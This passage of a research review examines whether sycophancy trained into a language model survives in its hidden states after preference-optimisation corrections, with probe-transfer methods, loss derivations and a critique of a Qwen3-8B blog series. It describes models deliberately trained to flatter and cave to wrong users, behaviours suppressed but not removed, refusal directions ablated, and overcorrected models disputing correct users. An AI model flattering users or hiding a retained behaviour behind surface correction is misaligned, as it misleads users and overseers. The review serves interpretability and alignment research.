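Scoring the probe against the corrected model's own labels tests whether the old direction predicts that model's remaining lapses into flattery. Scoring it against the induced model's labels tests whether the corrected model's hidden states still distinguish the prompts that used to bring on flattery from those that did not, and only this second test measures persistence directly.

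The induced model in the table illustrates why. If the correction left all four hidden states unchanged and altered only how later layers use them, persistence is complete, and the transferred probe has an AUROC of 1 with the induced model's labels. With the corrected model's own labels, the AUROC depends on where the model still flatters, even though the encoding is the same in every case. It is 1 if the model flatters only on A, 2/3 if only on B, 1/3 if only on C, and 0 if only on D. If the model never flatters, there are no positive cases and the AUROC is undefined.

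A model's own labels are still useful to a developer who wants to detect the remaining lapses, but they give less precise estimates as the correction improves, because there are fewer positive cases. The induced model's labels keep the same balance of cases for every model tested. They also simplify comparisons between models. Each prompt has the same label for every model, so the standard correction for paired AUROCs applies.

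The induced model's labels also have drawbacks. If the model flatters on nearly every prompt, there are too few honest answers to rank the flattering ones against. If its answers to the same prompt vary, a single answer makes a noisy label. Sampling several answers per prompt and using the rate of flattery as the label would help with both problems.

Most published transfer studies do not test whether a trained-in behaviour remains decodable. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) trains probes on base models' hidden states and responses, then tests how well they predict the instruction-tuned model's own responses once a jailbreak has bypassed its refusals. Tsatsos labels requests as safe or unsafe, regardless of how any model responds. This makes models easy to compare, but it tests only whether a property of the prompt remains decodable.

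Question difficulty can raise a transferred probe's score with either set of behavioural labels. Suppose there are 100 hard and 100 easy questions, and the induced model flatters on 60 of the hard ones and 20 of the easy ones, while the corrected model flatters on 15 and 5. A probe that detects only question difficulty would then have an AUROC of 0.71 with the induced model's labels and 0.64 with the corrected model's. Both scores could be mistaken for a trace of sycophancy. Comparing sycophantic and honest cases only within the same level of difficulty would bring both scores down to 0.5.

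### Why the base model is the necessary control

Researchers can never match prompts on everything that might matter, so they also need a model that has never had the induction. If the base model already represented how hard a question is, the probe that detects difficulty would score 0.71 there too. The measure of persistence is therefore a difference:

AUROC of the induced model's probe on the corrected model − AUROC of the same probe on the base model

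Both terms use the same prompts and the induced model's labels, so only the hidden states differ. In the difficulty example, the result is zero. In the pharynx experiment, the base model accounted for more than half of the transferred probe's signal above chance.

Probes for other behaviours need the same control. Laubrock cites work showing that the base model already represented whether someone was evaluating it, and that supervised fine-tuning amplified this representation. Tsatsos trained probes entirely on base models, and they still worked on those models' successors, so what they detected need not have come from safety training.

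Fresh probes need the same base-model control. If the correction moved the encoding to another axis, a fresh probe trained on the corrected model might score well, but so might one trained on the base model. Only a higher score on the corrected model than on the base model would be evidence that something from the induction survived in a new form.

Even a positive difference needs some caution, because fine-tuning also changes hidden states in ways unrelated to the behaviour. The corrected model was trained from the induced model, so if the correction changed the hidden states less than the induction had, almost any probe trained on the induced model would work better on the corrected model than on the base model.

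A researcher could fit probes for unrelated properties, such as the topic or length of the question, on the induced model and transfer them to the other two models. If these probes also worked better on the corrected model, part of the sycophancy probe's advantage there would be due to a general resemblance between the induced and corrected models. The control probes should start from an AUROC similar to the sycophancy probe's, since a probe that is perfect on all three models can't reveal any loss.

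A control that takes more work would repeat the whole procedure with the same amount of training, but without training the model to flatter. The researcher would fine-tune the base model on honest answers to the same questions, apply the same correction, and test the induced model's probe on the resulting model.

### What cosine similarity adds

Researchers sometimes fit a separate probe on each model and compare the two weight vectors by cosine similarity. In the two-number example, the similarity is 1 for the shifted model, −1 for the model with the flipped sign and 0 for the model whose information moved to the other axis. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even a value of 0.2 would suggest that the probes are related.

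A probe moved to a new model can perform poorly even when a probe trained on that model works well. Tsatsos derives that, if the two classes form equally round clouds and the only change is a rotation by an angle θ, the transferred probe achieves cos θ times the separation of the new model's own probe. If the new model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.92, the transferred probe would score about 0.89 after a rotation of 30 degrees, about 0.76 after 60 degrees, and no better than chance after 90 degrees.

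Hidden states do not vary equally in all directions, so the cosine between two probes' weight vectors can be misleadingly low or high. If two numbers in the hidden state are always equal, a probe that uses only the first gives the same scores as a probe that uses only the second, yet their weight vectors have a cosine of 0. Conversely, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) have a cosine of 0.995, but the probes can perform very differently. If the first number is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the second varies between −50 and +50 for unrelated reasons, the extra weight of 0.1 adds noise of up to 5 in either direction and makes the second probe unreliable.

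Such outsized numbers do occur in language models. Tsatsos found that, without rescaling, a few of them dominated the cosine between the safety directions of a base model and its successor. Within a single model family, that cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts used. When both models were put on a common scale, the choice of scale changed the cosines by at most 0.013 at the layers studied.

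On that common scale, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the developers' own chat models. The size of the rotation did not predict how the probe's accuracy changed. In the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the available separation, more than the 82 to 86 per cent expected from the angles. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that did not affect the probes' output.

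Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". Most of these rotated by similar amounts under distillation. A rotated sycophancy direction would likewise be weak evidence that preference optimisation had targeted sycophancy, unless unrelated directions stayed the same.

Sampling noise also lowers the cosine between probes. Two probes fitted on separate halves of the prompts for one model will not have identical weights, and their cosine gives a realistic ceiling for comparisons between models. Without that ceiling, a cosine of 0.4 between the induced and corrected models' probes could reflect a real change or too few prompts.

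### Which directions survive post-training

The best evidence on transfer comes from studies that compare base models with their post-trained versions. These studies show how well a probe can work on a changed model, and how much this depends on what the probe detects. However, ordinary post-training usually changes a model much more than a small corrective adapter does, and few of the studies involve a behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model and then removed.

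A truthfulness probe built on a base model also works well on the instruction-tuned version. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, computed the direction from the average hidden state of false statements to that of true ones, using five sets of statements to build it and a sixth to test it. The direction from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified 95.9 per cent of statements about cities in the instruction-tuned version, compared with 94.7 per cent for the instruction-tuned model's own direction. Across all six test sets, the transferred direction's accuracy ranged from 2.3 points below to 3.8 points above that of the model's own direction. It also worked about as well as the model's own direction for switching answers between "true" and "false".

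Refusal directions, by contrast, transferred poorly from the base model to the instruction-tuned model. Du and colleagues computed the direction from harmless to harmful prompts in each model's hidden states and tested both directions on the instruction-tuned model, which refused 98 per cent of harmful requests without intervention. Removing its own direction from its hidden states cut this to 1 per cent, but removing the base model's direction left it at 95 per cent. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8 per cent.

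These results concern steering, and a probe might still transfer where steering fails. Tsatsos tested probes for unsafe prompts on the same pair of Llama models, and the base model's probe scored slightly higher on the instruction-tuned version (0.925) than on the base model (0.908). The two studies used different prompts and chose their layers and token positions differently, so comparing them doesn't show why their results differ. The results are still compatible, because a probe works if harmful and harmless prompts remain separated along its direction, while steering works only if later layers respond to that direction by refusing.

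In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how fine-tuning can change behaviour without creating new directions. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. Dictionaries trained on base models reconstructed the hidden states of chat models only about 7 to 9 per cent less well than the relevant comparison. But where the two models' hidden states differed most, the models shared only between a tenth and a half of their active features. The base models' features were still useful, but the chat models activated them on different text.

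Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features that responded most to harmful prompts in the base version of Gemma-2-2B and the 64 that responded most in the chat version. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined each set into an approximate refusal direction and removed each direction separately from the chat model. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features reduced the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100 per cent to about 10 per cent, while removing the one built from the base model's features reduced it only to about 70 per cent. If a correction redistributed sycophancy among existing features in this way, the induced model's probe could fail even though the corrected model had developed no new features.

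Token position also affects transfer. Laubrock fitted probes on six families of base models to tell human-written texts from AI-generated ones, then moved them between the base and post-trained versions. At the tokens of the text itself, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at every depth. At the last token of the prompt, it reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. For scale, a drop in d′ from 2 to 1 lowers AUROC from 0.92 to 0.76.

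Many probes at the text tokens already had maximum scores, which could hide some loss. But scores on the short chat messages had room to fall, and the largest loss there was only 0.16. Sycophancy studies often read the last prompt token, where Laubrock's probes transferred worst. A transferred probe could score poorly there because of a general change in how the model prepares its answer. Also testing the probe at the tokens of the user's claim would help show whether the information had disappeared or only changed form near the answer.

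Leask and Al Moubayed describe a probe that can adapt to some of these changes. They express its direction as a weighted sum of the hidden states of as few as ten example prompts, without losing performance on the task. In the table's induced model, subtracting C's hidden state from A's gives (3, 0), which points along the first axis, as the original probe does. In the model whose information moved to the other axis, the same subtraction gives (0, 3), which is the new direction. The subtraction also gives the correct sign in the flipped model.

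Leask and Al Moubayed report that some probes transfer badly from a base model to its fine-tuned version partly because of affine changes to the space, meaning combinations of shifting, stretching and rotating that apply equally to every hidden state. Their method is unaffected by these changes. If a probe rebuilt with it worked on a corrected model where the ordinary transferred probe had failed, that would suggest that the old arrangement of prompts survived in new coordinates. A fresh probe cannot show this, because it can find any arrangement that separates the labels.

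A 2026 experiment on Qwen3.6-27B addressed preference optimisation more directly, but its results are too weak to settle much. The researchers used two probes, one for fabricated claims and one for poor reasoning, to choose the preferred responses for DPO. After 200 training steps, the original probes' results had barely changed, while the AUROC of fresh probes had risen from 0.472 to 0.528. The researchers concluded that the model had learned something along an axis the original probes could not detect.

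The fresh probes began 0.028 below chance and ended 0.028 above it. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, a score of 0.528 would need about 850 positive and 850 negative cases to be two standard errors above 0.5. The steady rise across checkpoints adds little evidence, since neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model and the test cases did not change. An earlier round of the same analysis had also failed because the trained adapter silently did not load, so every "checkpoint" was the original model. Comparing the two models' output probabilities on one prompt before running any probes would have caught the error.

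## What preference optimisation changes inside a model

Preference losses don't act directly on hidden states, but they determine how strongly training pushes on each example and when the push stops. This affects how much of the induced model a correction is likely to leave in place.

### The DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO as a way to learn from human preferences without reinforcement learning. For each training pair, let x be the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response (here the honest answer) and y⁻ the rejected one (the flattering answer). Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π_ref(y|x) the probability that the frozen reference model gives to it. DPO computes

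Δ = [log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)] − [log π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x)]

The first bracket measures how strongly the current model favours the honest answer, and the second measures the same for the reference model. Δ is therefore the change since training began. The loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(βΔ)

where σ is the same function as in a logistic probe and β is a constant, often 0.1. Differentiating the loss gives the direction in which training moves the weights:

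−∇L_DPO = β · σ(−βΔ) · [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

The bracket makes the honest answer more likely and the flattering one less likely, while the factor σ(−βΔ) scales the pair's effect on the weights. When training starts, the model is identical to the reference model, so the scaled margin βΔ is 0 and the factor is 0.5 for every pair. The factor falls to 0.047 at a scaled margin of 3 and to 0.0008 at 7.13. That is about 625 times smaller than at the start, so the pair has almost no further effect.

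With β = 0.1, a scaled margin of 7.13 means Δ is 71.3. This multiplies the odds of the honest answer over the flattering one by about 10³¹, but the change per token is modest because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If both answers have 100 tokens, the model can reach this margin by making each honest token 1.43 times as likely and each flattering token 0.70 times as likely.

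The formula comes from a problem that does include a penalty for drift. In that problem, a model earns a reward r(x, y) for each response and pays β times its KL divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far the two models' probabilities differ. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the best solution as

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, which leaves βΔ.

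The resulting loss has no separate penalty for drift. The reference model enters only through the difference between the two responses' log-ratios in each training pair. If the honest answer's log-probability falls by 10 and the flattering answer's by 81.3, Δ is still 71.3 and the loss is unchanged, even though both answers have become less likely and the probability has moved to responses outside the data. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, DPO limits how far the ratio between the two responses moves from the reference model's ratio, but does not keep the probability of either response close to its original value.

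### SimPO, IPO and GRPO

*SimPO* (2024) removes the reference model and compares the two responses by their average log-probability per token:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is the margin by which the preferred response should outscore the other. Dividing by length stops the loss from favouring a response merely because of its length.

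IPO keeps the reference model but replaces DPO's loss with a squared error around a fixed target:

L_IPO = (Δ − 1/(2τ))²

If τ is 0.1, the target is 5. Training widens the gap between the two responses when it is below the target and narrows it when it is above. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports that IPO's inventors were concerned that DPO could restrain a model too little and make its choices deterministic. The risk is greatest when the same response always wins, as the honest answer does over the flattering one in a sycophancy correction.

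A made-up pair of answers shows how differently the three losses behave. Suppose both answers have 100 tokens, and the induced model gives the flattering answer a log-probability of −30 and the honest one −90. This gap is plausible because the induction trained the model on such flattering answers. The table uses β = 0.1 for DPO, τ = 0.1 for IPO, and β = 2 and γ = 1 for SimPO.

| Change towards the honest answer (Δ) | Answer the model favours | DPO weight | Effect of IPO | SimPO weight |
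|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flattering, by 60 | 0.50 | Pushes apart | 0.90 |
| 5 | Flattering, by 55 | 0.38 | None | 0.89 |
| 60 | Neither | 0.002 | Pulls back | 0.73 |
| 110 | Honest, by 50 | 0.00002 | Pulls back | 0.50 |

The DPO and SimPO weights are not on the same scale, so it is more useful to compare how each changes down its column. DPO's weight is close to zero by the time the model rates the two answers equally. SimPO's is still large at that point, because its loss depends on which answer is more likely now and not on how much their likelihoods have changed. IPO stops while the model still strongly favours the flattering answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens whenever the reference model favours the rejected response by more than IPO's target.

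A model can start answering honestly long before it gives the honest answer in a pair a higher probability than the flattering one. It writes one token at a time, so making "Actually" a more likely first word than "Yes" may be enough to produce an honest answer, even if the rest of the flattering answer remains highly probable after "Yes". DPO and IPO would both allow this kind of correction.

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method and needs no fixed pairs. The model writes a group of G responses to each prompt, and a reward model or a rule gives each response a score r_i. GRPO converts the scores into advantages:

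A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The loss is then

L_GRPO = −(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t min(ρ_it A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where ρ_it is the current probability of token t in response i divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. The clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by much more than a fraction ε in one round. The last term is an explicit drift penalty, though researchers sometimes set its β to zero.

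If two of four answers are honest and score 1 while the other two flatter and score 0, the honest ones have an advantage of +1 and the flattering ones −1. If all four are honest and score 1, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect. GRPO therefore also stops training against flattery once it disappears from the sampled answers. Because GRPO trains on the model's current answers, it can penalise forms of flattery that a fixed set of pairs misses.

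On these grounds, one might expect IPO to make the smallest change and SimPO one of the largest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a model is freer to drift without a reference anchor. GRPO's result should depend on its drift penalty, which in a correction usually pulls the model back towards its sycophantic starting point. But this reasoning concerns output probabilities, and the learning rate and training length may matter just as much. In the Qwen3-8B series, for example, the induced model's probe failed after IPO, the method with the most modest target.

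### The bypass in GPT-2

The idea that preference optimisation suppresses a behaviour without removing it comes largely from Lee and colleagues' study of toxicity in GPT2-medium. They trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments, and it separated toxic from non-toxic ones with 94 per cent accuracy. They then searched the model's weights for vectors pointing in nearly the same direction as the probe.

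These vectors belong to the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. A block adds the following to the hidden state h:

MLP(h) = Σ_i f(k_i · h) v_i

Each key vector k_i determines how strongly its value vector v_i contributes, and the function f stays near zero unless k_i · h is positive. The value vectors closest to the toxicity probe mostly promoted insults and swear words.

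Lee and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences as prompts for the DPO data. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuations, and the rejected ones came from a version of GPT-2 steered towards toxicity with the probe. They prepared 24,576 pairs, but training converged after about 6,000. On 1,199 prompts known to elicit extremely toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

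Every parameter vector in the trained model, including the toxic keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its counterpart in the original. The toxic values contributed less because the hidden states shifted slightly, which lowered their dot product with the toxic keys.

The shift came from changes to value vectors in earlier layers, even though many of these vectors had moved in the opposite direction to it. In GPT-2, f is slightly negative for inactive keys, and most keys are inactive on any given token. Multiplying the changes by these small negative numbers reversed their direction, so thousands of tiny changes added up to the shift that avoided the toxic keys.

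When Lee and colleagues reactivated seven toxic vectors by multiplying their keys by ten, toxicity rose to 0.458, with no loss of fluency. This is good evidence that the trained model could still produce toxic text through the mechanism it had before training. The evidence would be stronger if they had also made the same change to the original GPT-2, since larger toxic keys might raise toxicity in any version of the model.

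The cosine similarities are weaker evidence of shallow change than they appear. The changes that cut toxicity by more than half left every cosine above 0.99, so this measure does not separate trivial changes from important ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that the weights moved so little because of the KL penalty in preference training. But DPO's loss has no separate KL term, and a short training run with small steps could have had the same effect.

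Their evidence also concerns weights, whereas a probe takes hidden states as input. The two are connected here because hidden states for different prompts moved in a consistent direction at layer 19, the layer they examined most closely. If the shift is the same for every prompt, a transferred probe's AUROC, measured against the induced model's labels, does not change. The probe would therefore keep working after a bypass of this kind, even though the model no longer shows the behaviour.

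GPT-2 learned toxicity from pretraining on web text, and DPO reduced it without eliminating it. The study establishes suppression in that setting. A behaviour recently added with an adapter may rely on fewer parts of the model, so a correction might undo it more directly.

### Whether the change is simple in larger models

In the strongest version of the suppression account, DPO adds roughly the same vector to every hidden state. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on two datasets of general conversation. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the original model's final-layer hidden state from the trained model's. Most of these shifts had a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.96 with the average shift. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model's hidden states almost restored the original model's behaviour.

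Even at a cosine similarity of 0.94, the part of a shift that is perpendicular to the average shift is about a third of the shift's total length. That part can differ between prompts, and it could contain what a probe detects.

A constant shift at the final layer would also be a crude correction. The model computes each token's score from the dot product of the final hidden state and that token's vector, so adding the same vector everywhere changes each token's score by the same amount in every context, apart from a rescaling step. This could make the model more inclined to disagree, but could not make it disagree only when the user is wrong. It would still do well on JNK234's test, because the user is wrong in all 500 questions.

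Raina and colleagues also argue mathematically that the shift must follow a single direction, but their argument treats a whole response as one token. For a single token, the gap between the two log-probabilities is h · (e⁺ − e⁻), where h is the hidden state and e⁺ and e⁻ are the output vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. Real responses have many tokens, each with its own hidden state, and every pair of responses involves different output vectors. The cosine experiment does not test the argument, because it compares each shift with the average shift rather than with e⁺ − e⁻.

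The preprint concludes that DPO teaches models to behave without changing what they believe. Measurements of final-layer shifts are far from enough to support that conclusion. I take them as modest evidence that DPO's effect on LLaMA-2-7B had a large shared component near the output. A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning would show whether this is specific to preference optimisation.

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, instead located the change mainly in the middle of the network. He compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. He replaced the original model's hidden states at one layer with the tuned model's, let the remaining layers run as usual, and measured how much more the model then favoured the preferred response. In a regression predicting this gain from the distance between the two models' hidden states,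 only layer 8 of the 16 had a non-zero coefficient.

A patched hidden state includes everything that earlier layers have contributed, and later layers still have to turn it into words, so the effect is largest where enough of the tuned model's computation has accumulated in a form that the original model's later layers can use. The middle-layer peak therefore does not show that tuning changed mainly those layers. The regression coefficient is also negative, at −0.18, so a larger difference at layer 8 was associated with a smaller gain, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that this layer holds the alignment.

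Chaudhury also patched in only the four largest components of the tuned hidden states at layer 9. This increased the preference for the better response by 161.6 log units on average, compared with 160.3 for the full hidden states. The paper's text gives the four components' share of the variation as about 15 per cent, but its results table lists a variance ratio of 0.986. If 0.986 is the share, the four components contained almost all the variation in the full hidden states, so the similar result is unsurprising.

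It is also unclear how much the study shows about preference optimisation. The methods section says the tuned model was produced by supervised fine-tuning, while a figure labels it as DPO. Either way, the comparison covers every difference between the two released models. The result suggests that a few components at a middle layer can account for much of that difference in this one pair of small models, but it does not isolate what a preference loss contributed.

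Lee and colleagues found changes spread over many layers, while Raina and colleagues emphasise the last third of the network and Chaudhury emphasises the middle. These differences may come from the models or the methods, but they mean the three studies don't clearly support a single mechanism. They are also a reason to probe every layer, because a correction that leaves an early encoding intact could still change a later one.

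### Whether the method makes a difference

Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested whether preference training also gives a model new features. They studied Gemma-2-9b-it, a chat model from Google, and a version trained further with SimPO. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, which learns a shared list of features and gives each one a direction in each model. When they compared the two models directly at layer 20, they found no features unique to either.

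This fits the idea that SimPO reused existing features, but the comparison classified features by the relative lengths of their vectors in the two models. A feature could therefore point in a completely different direction in the second model and still count as shared. Such a rotation would make a transferred probe fail.

The two models also behaved fairly similarly. SimPO raised Gemma's rating by 20 points on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote between anonymous answers. Under the standard Elo formula, that lead corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of direct comparisons. A small internal difference is unsurprising when behaviour differs this little, but a correction that almost eliminates sycophancy might need a larger internal change.

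Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each chat model with the original pretrained Gemma. They found 113 features unique to the ordinary chat model and 92 unique to the SimPO version, which a language model sorted into categories. They report that the share of safety features was 32.8 per cent higher in the SimPO version and the share of instruction-following features 151.7 per cent higher, while the share for hallucination detection was 68.5 per cent lower. The published shares imply that the ordinary chat model had roughly 18 safety features, two instruction-following features and four hallucination features, compared with 19, four and one in the SimPO version. Differences this small could easily be noise, especially since the features came from two separately trained crosscoders.

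An appendix applies the same analysis to a DPO version of Gemma. Safety features decreased by 9 per cent, whereas they increased under SimPO, but this is again a difference of about two features. I therefore give more weight to the direct comparison, which found no unique features, than to the account of what each method strengthened. The direct comparison is evidence of shallow change in one SimPO model at one layer.

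The broadest comparison of methods comes from Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They trained three chat models of three to four billion parameters with six methods, using low-rank adapters and versions of UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses. Besides DPO, SimPO and GRPO, they tested PPO, an older reinforcement learning method; ORPO, which adds a preference term to the supervised fine-tuning loss; and KTO, which learns from single responses labelled as desirable or undesirable.

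For each resulting model, the researchers trained new probes to distinguish preferred from rejected responses using the difference between their hidden states. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 0.851 | 0.906 | 0.938 |
| DPO | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.908 |
| SimPO | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.938 |
| PPO | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.938 |
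| ORPO | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.912 |
| GRPO | 0.904 | 0.959 | 0.967 |
| KTO | 0.971 | 0.980 | 0.988 |

DPO lowered the AUROC by 0.030 in both Llama and Qwen but had almost no effect on SmolLM. With 10,000 pairs per model, the sampling error of each AUROC should be well under 0.01, so the drops are probably not due to the choice of test pairs. They could still be due to random variation between training runs, which only repeated runs would reveal.

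SimPO's scores match those of the original models to within 0.001. This could mean that SimPO preserves the internal organisation of preferences, as Sinha and colleagues conclude, or that the training had little effect of any kind. They trained for one pass through the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is very low for an adapter. On a general chat benchmark scored by a language model, SimPO changed Llama's average from 6.33 to 6.62 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 7.33. DPO used the same learning rate, so these runs suggest that the two losses can have different effects under similar settings.

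The high scores for GRPO and KTO are harder to interpret. Sinha and colleagues drew the probing examples from the version of the dataset that matched each training method, so part of KTO's advantage could come from easier examples. PPO and GRPO used the same version, which makes GRPO's increase over PPO more credible. But Sinha and colleagues ran GRPO with the drift penalty set to zero, so they did not test how that penalty affects the hidden states.

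After ORPO training, Llama's benchmark average fell from 6.33 to 2.12, so the lower probe AUROC may reflect a damaged model. A probe for sycophancy could weaken for the same reason. A study of persistence should therefore check that corrective training has left the model's general abilities intact.

To explain the lower scores after DPO, Sinha and colleagues trained crosscoders on the original and trained models. Most features were shared, but DPO appeared to rotate many of them. This would conflict with the idea that DPO only adds one vector, because adding a constant vector would not rotate features. However, about 95 per cent of the crosscoders' features were inactive by the end of training. For Llama, the comparison also used layers 12 to 14 for DPO but layers 10 to 12 for SimPO, so the apparent difference between the two methods could partly be due to the different layers.

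The study's results varied with the method and the model, which is evidence against a universal rule that preference optimisation leaves hidden states unchanged. The study bears only indirectly on persistence, because Sinha and colleagues neither introduced a behaviour nor applied a probe trained on one model to another. Their probes detected which of two finished responses people would prefer, a distinction that all three chat models already represented well. A correction could erase a particular habit while leaving general preferences as easy to decode as before, or do the reverse.

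## The sycophancy experiments on Qwen3-8B

JNK234's six-part blog series is one person's work on one model and has not been peer reviewed. Part 1 (*I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*) covers inducing sycophancy and correcting it with DPO. The next three parts add SimPO (Part 2, *DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It*), IPO (Part 3, *Deeper Alignment Made a Worse Model*) and GRPO (Part 4, *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*). In Part 5 (*Constitutional AI Beat Every Method I'd Tried*), the researcher builds two corrections from written rules, and in Part 6 (*My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy*), applies the probes to them.

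Several results changed between posts, sometimes without comment, and the researcher proposed a new explanation after almost every method. The numbers therefore need checking against each other before they can be used as evidence for or against persistence.

### Inducing and measuring sycophancy

The researcher started with 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and applied four kinds of pressure to each: the user cites a professor, claims that everyone knows the answer, mentions an argument about it, or appeals to logic. About 30 per cent of the sycophantic answers were meant to agree mildly, half to agree enthusiastically, and the rest to flatter without restraint. The researcher then trained Qwen3-8B on the 3,236 examples in three passes of supervised fine-tuning.

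A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged more than 20,000 responses from each version of the model, in three groups:

- 7,268 responses to factual questions, some of which came with a wrong suggestion from the user. The answer rate is how often the model accepted the suggestion.
- 4,888 responses in which the user challenged the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The flip rate is how often it gave up a correct answer.
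- 8,500 assessments of poems, arguments and mathematical solutions. The feedback rate is how often the model's verdict followed the user's stated feelings about the work.

The aggregate score is the unweighted average of the three rates. Some TruthfulQA questions appear in both the training data and the test. JNK234 tracked seen and unseen questions separately but reports only combined figures in the posts. JNK234 also reports no check of the judge against human raters there.

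Fine-tuning raised the aggregate from 0.256 to 0.467 and the flip rate from 26 to 60 per cent. The training data contained only factual questions, yet the rate at which the model flattered bad arguments also rose, from 3 to 39 per cent. Flattery of mathematical solutions fell slightly, from 7 to 4 per cent.

### How the corrected models behaved

DPO on 3,074 pairs brought the aggregate down to 0.268, close to its starting value. The flip rate returned to 26 per cent and flattery of arguments to 4 per cent. Only the answer rate stayed clearly above the base model's.

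| Model | Aggregate | Answer rate | Flip rate | Feedback rate | Accuracy without pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.256 | 0.393 | 0.259 | 0.115 | 0.616 |
| Induced | 0.467 | 0.604 | 0.600 | 0.196 | 0.485 |
| DPO | 0.268 | 0.447 | 0.264 | 0.095 | 0.577 |
| SimPO | 0.176 | 0.275 | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.558 |
| IPO | 0.281 | 0.417 | 0.257 | 0.170 | 0.466 |
| GRPO | 0.169 | 0.311 | 0.082 | 0.113 | 0.531 |
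| Induced, second version | 0.447 | 0.593 | 0.552 | 0.195 | – |
| Constitutional SFT | 0.348 | 0.518 | 0.385 | 0.142 | – |
| Constitutional DPO | 0.166 | 0.289 | 0.146 | 0.061 | – |

The last two corrections are adapted from constitutional AI, a method that replaces human ratings with written principles. JNK234 wrote seven principles, one of which tells the model not to change its answer just because the user disagrees. The 72-billion-parameter model used them to criticise and rewrite the induced model's answers, which left 2,683 usable rewrites. Constitutional SFT trains the model to imitate the rewrites, and constitutional DPO trains it to prefer each rewrite to the original answer.

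In Part 5, JNK234 ranks constitutional DPO first, GRPO second and SimPO third. However, either SimPO's aggregate or at least one of its three rates must be wrong. The rates average 0.146, which doesn't match the aggregate, whereas the other eight aggregates in the table match the averages of their rates to within about 0.001. If SimPO's rates are right, it should rank first.

The methods were also tuned unequally. The posts describe one DPO run but four each for SimPO, IPO and GRPO, and JNK234 chose among those partly by how sycophantic the results were. The final SimPO run made three passes through the pairs, while the DPO run made one pass at four times the learning rate. DPO might also have done better with a second run.

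Constitutional DPO has a different advantage because the model that wrote its preferred answers also judged the results, and a judge may favour answers in its own style. The rewritten answers were longer than the originals too, with a median of 432 characters against 368. JNK234 puts the gap at about 10 per cent, but the medians differ by 17 per cent. JNK234 concedes that both the training and the judge may have rewarded length.

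JNK234 concludes from the two constitutional methods that a model learns honesty from contrast and not from imitation. The comparison doesn't isolate that difference, because constitutional SFT made 40 updates to the weights and constitutional DPO made 160, at the same learning rate. Longer SFT training might have closed some of the gap.

Training that reduces sycophancy can also make a model dispute users who are right. *Inoculate or Reflect*, a small 2026 experiment that also used Qwen3-8B, induced sycophancy about greatest common divisors and then corrected it by training the model on reflections about what mattered in the conversation. Agreement with wrong users fell from 52 to 2 per cent, but the model now disputed 54 per cent of correct users. JNK234's factual test includes prompts with a correct suggestion, but the posts don't report how often the corrected models rejected it. Two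 other results may be signs of overcorrection. The SimPO model's sycophancy rate when assessing mathematics rose to 9.5 per cent, from the base model's 6.8, and the GRPO model hedged in 18.4 per cent of its answers.

These caveats cast little doubt on the main behavioural result, that the induction had a large effect and most of the corrections reversed most of it. The ranking of the three best methods is less certain, because their scores differ by at most 0.010 and one of those scores is unreliable.

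### The probe results

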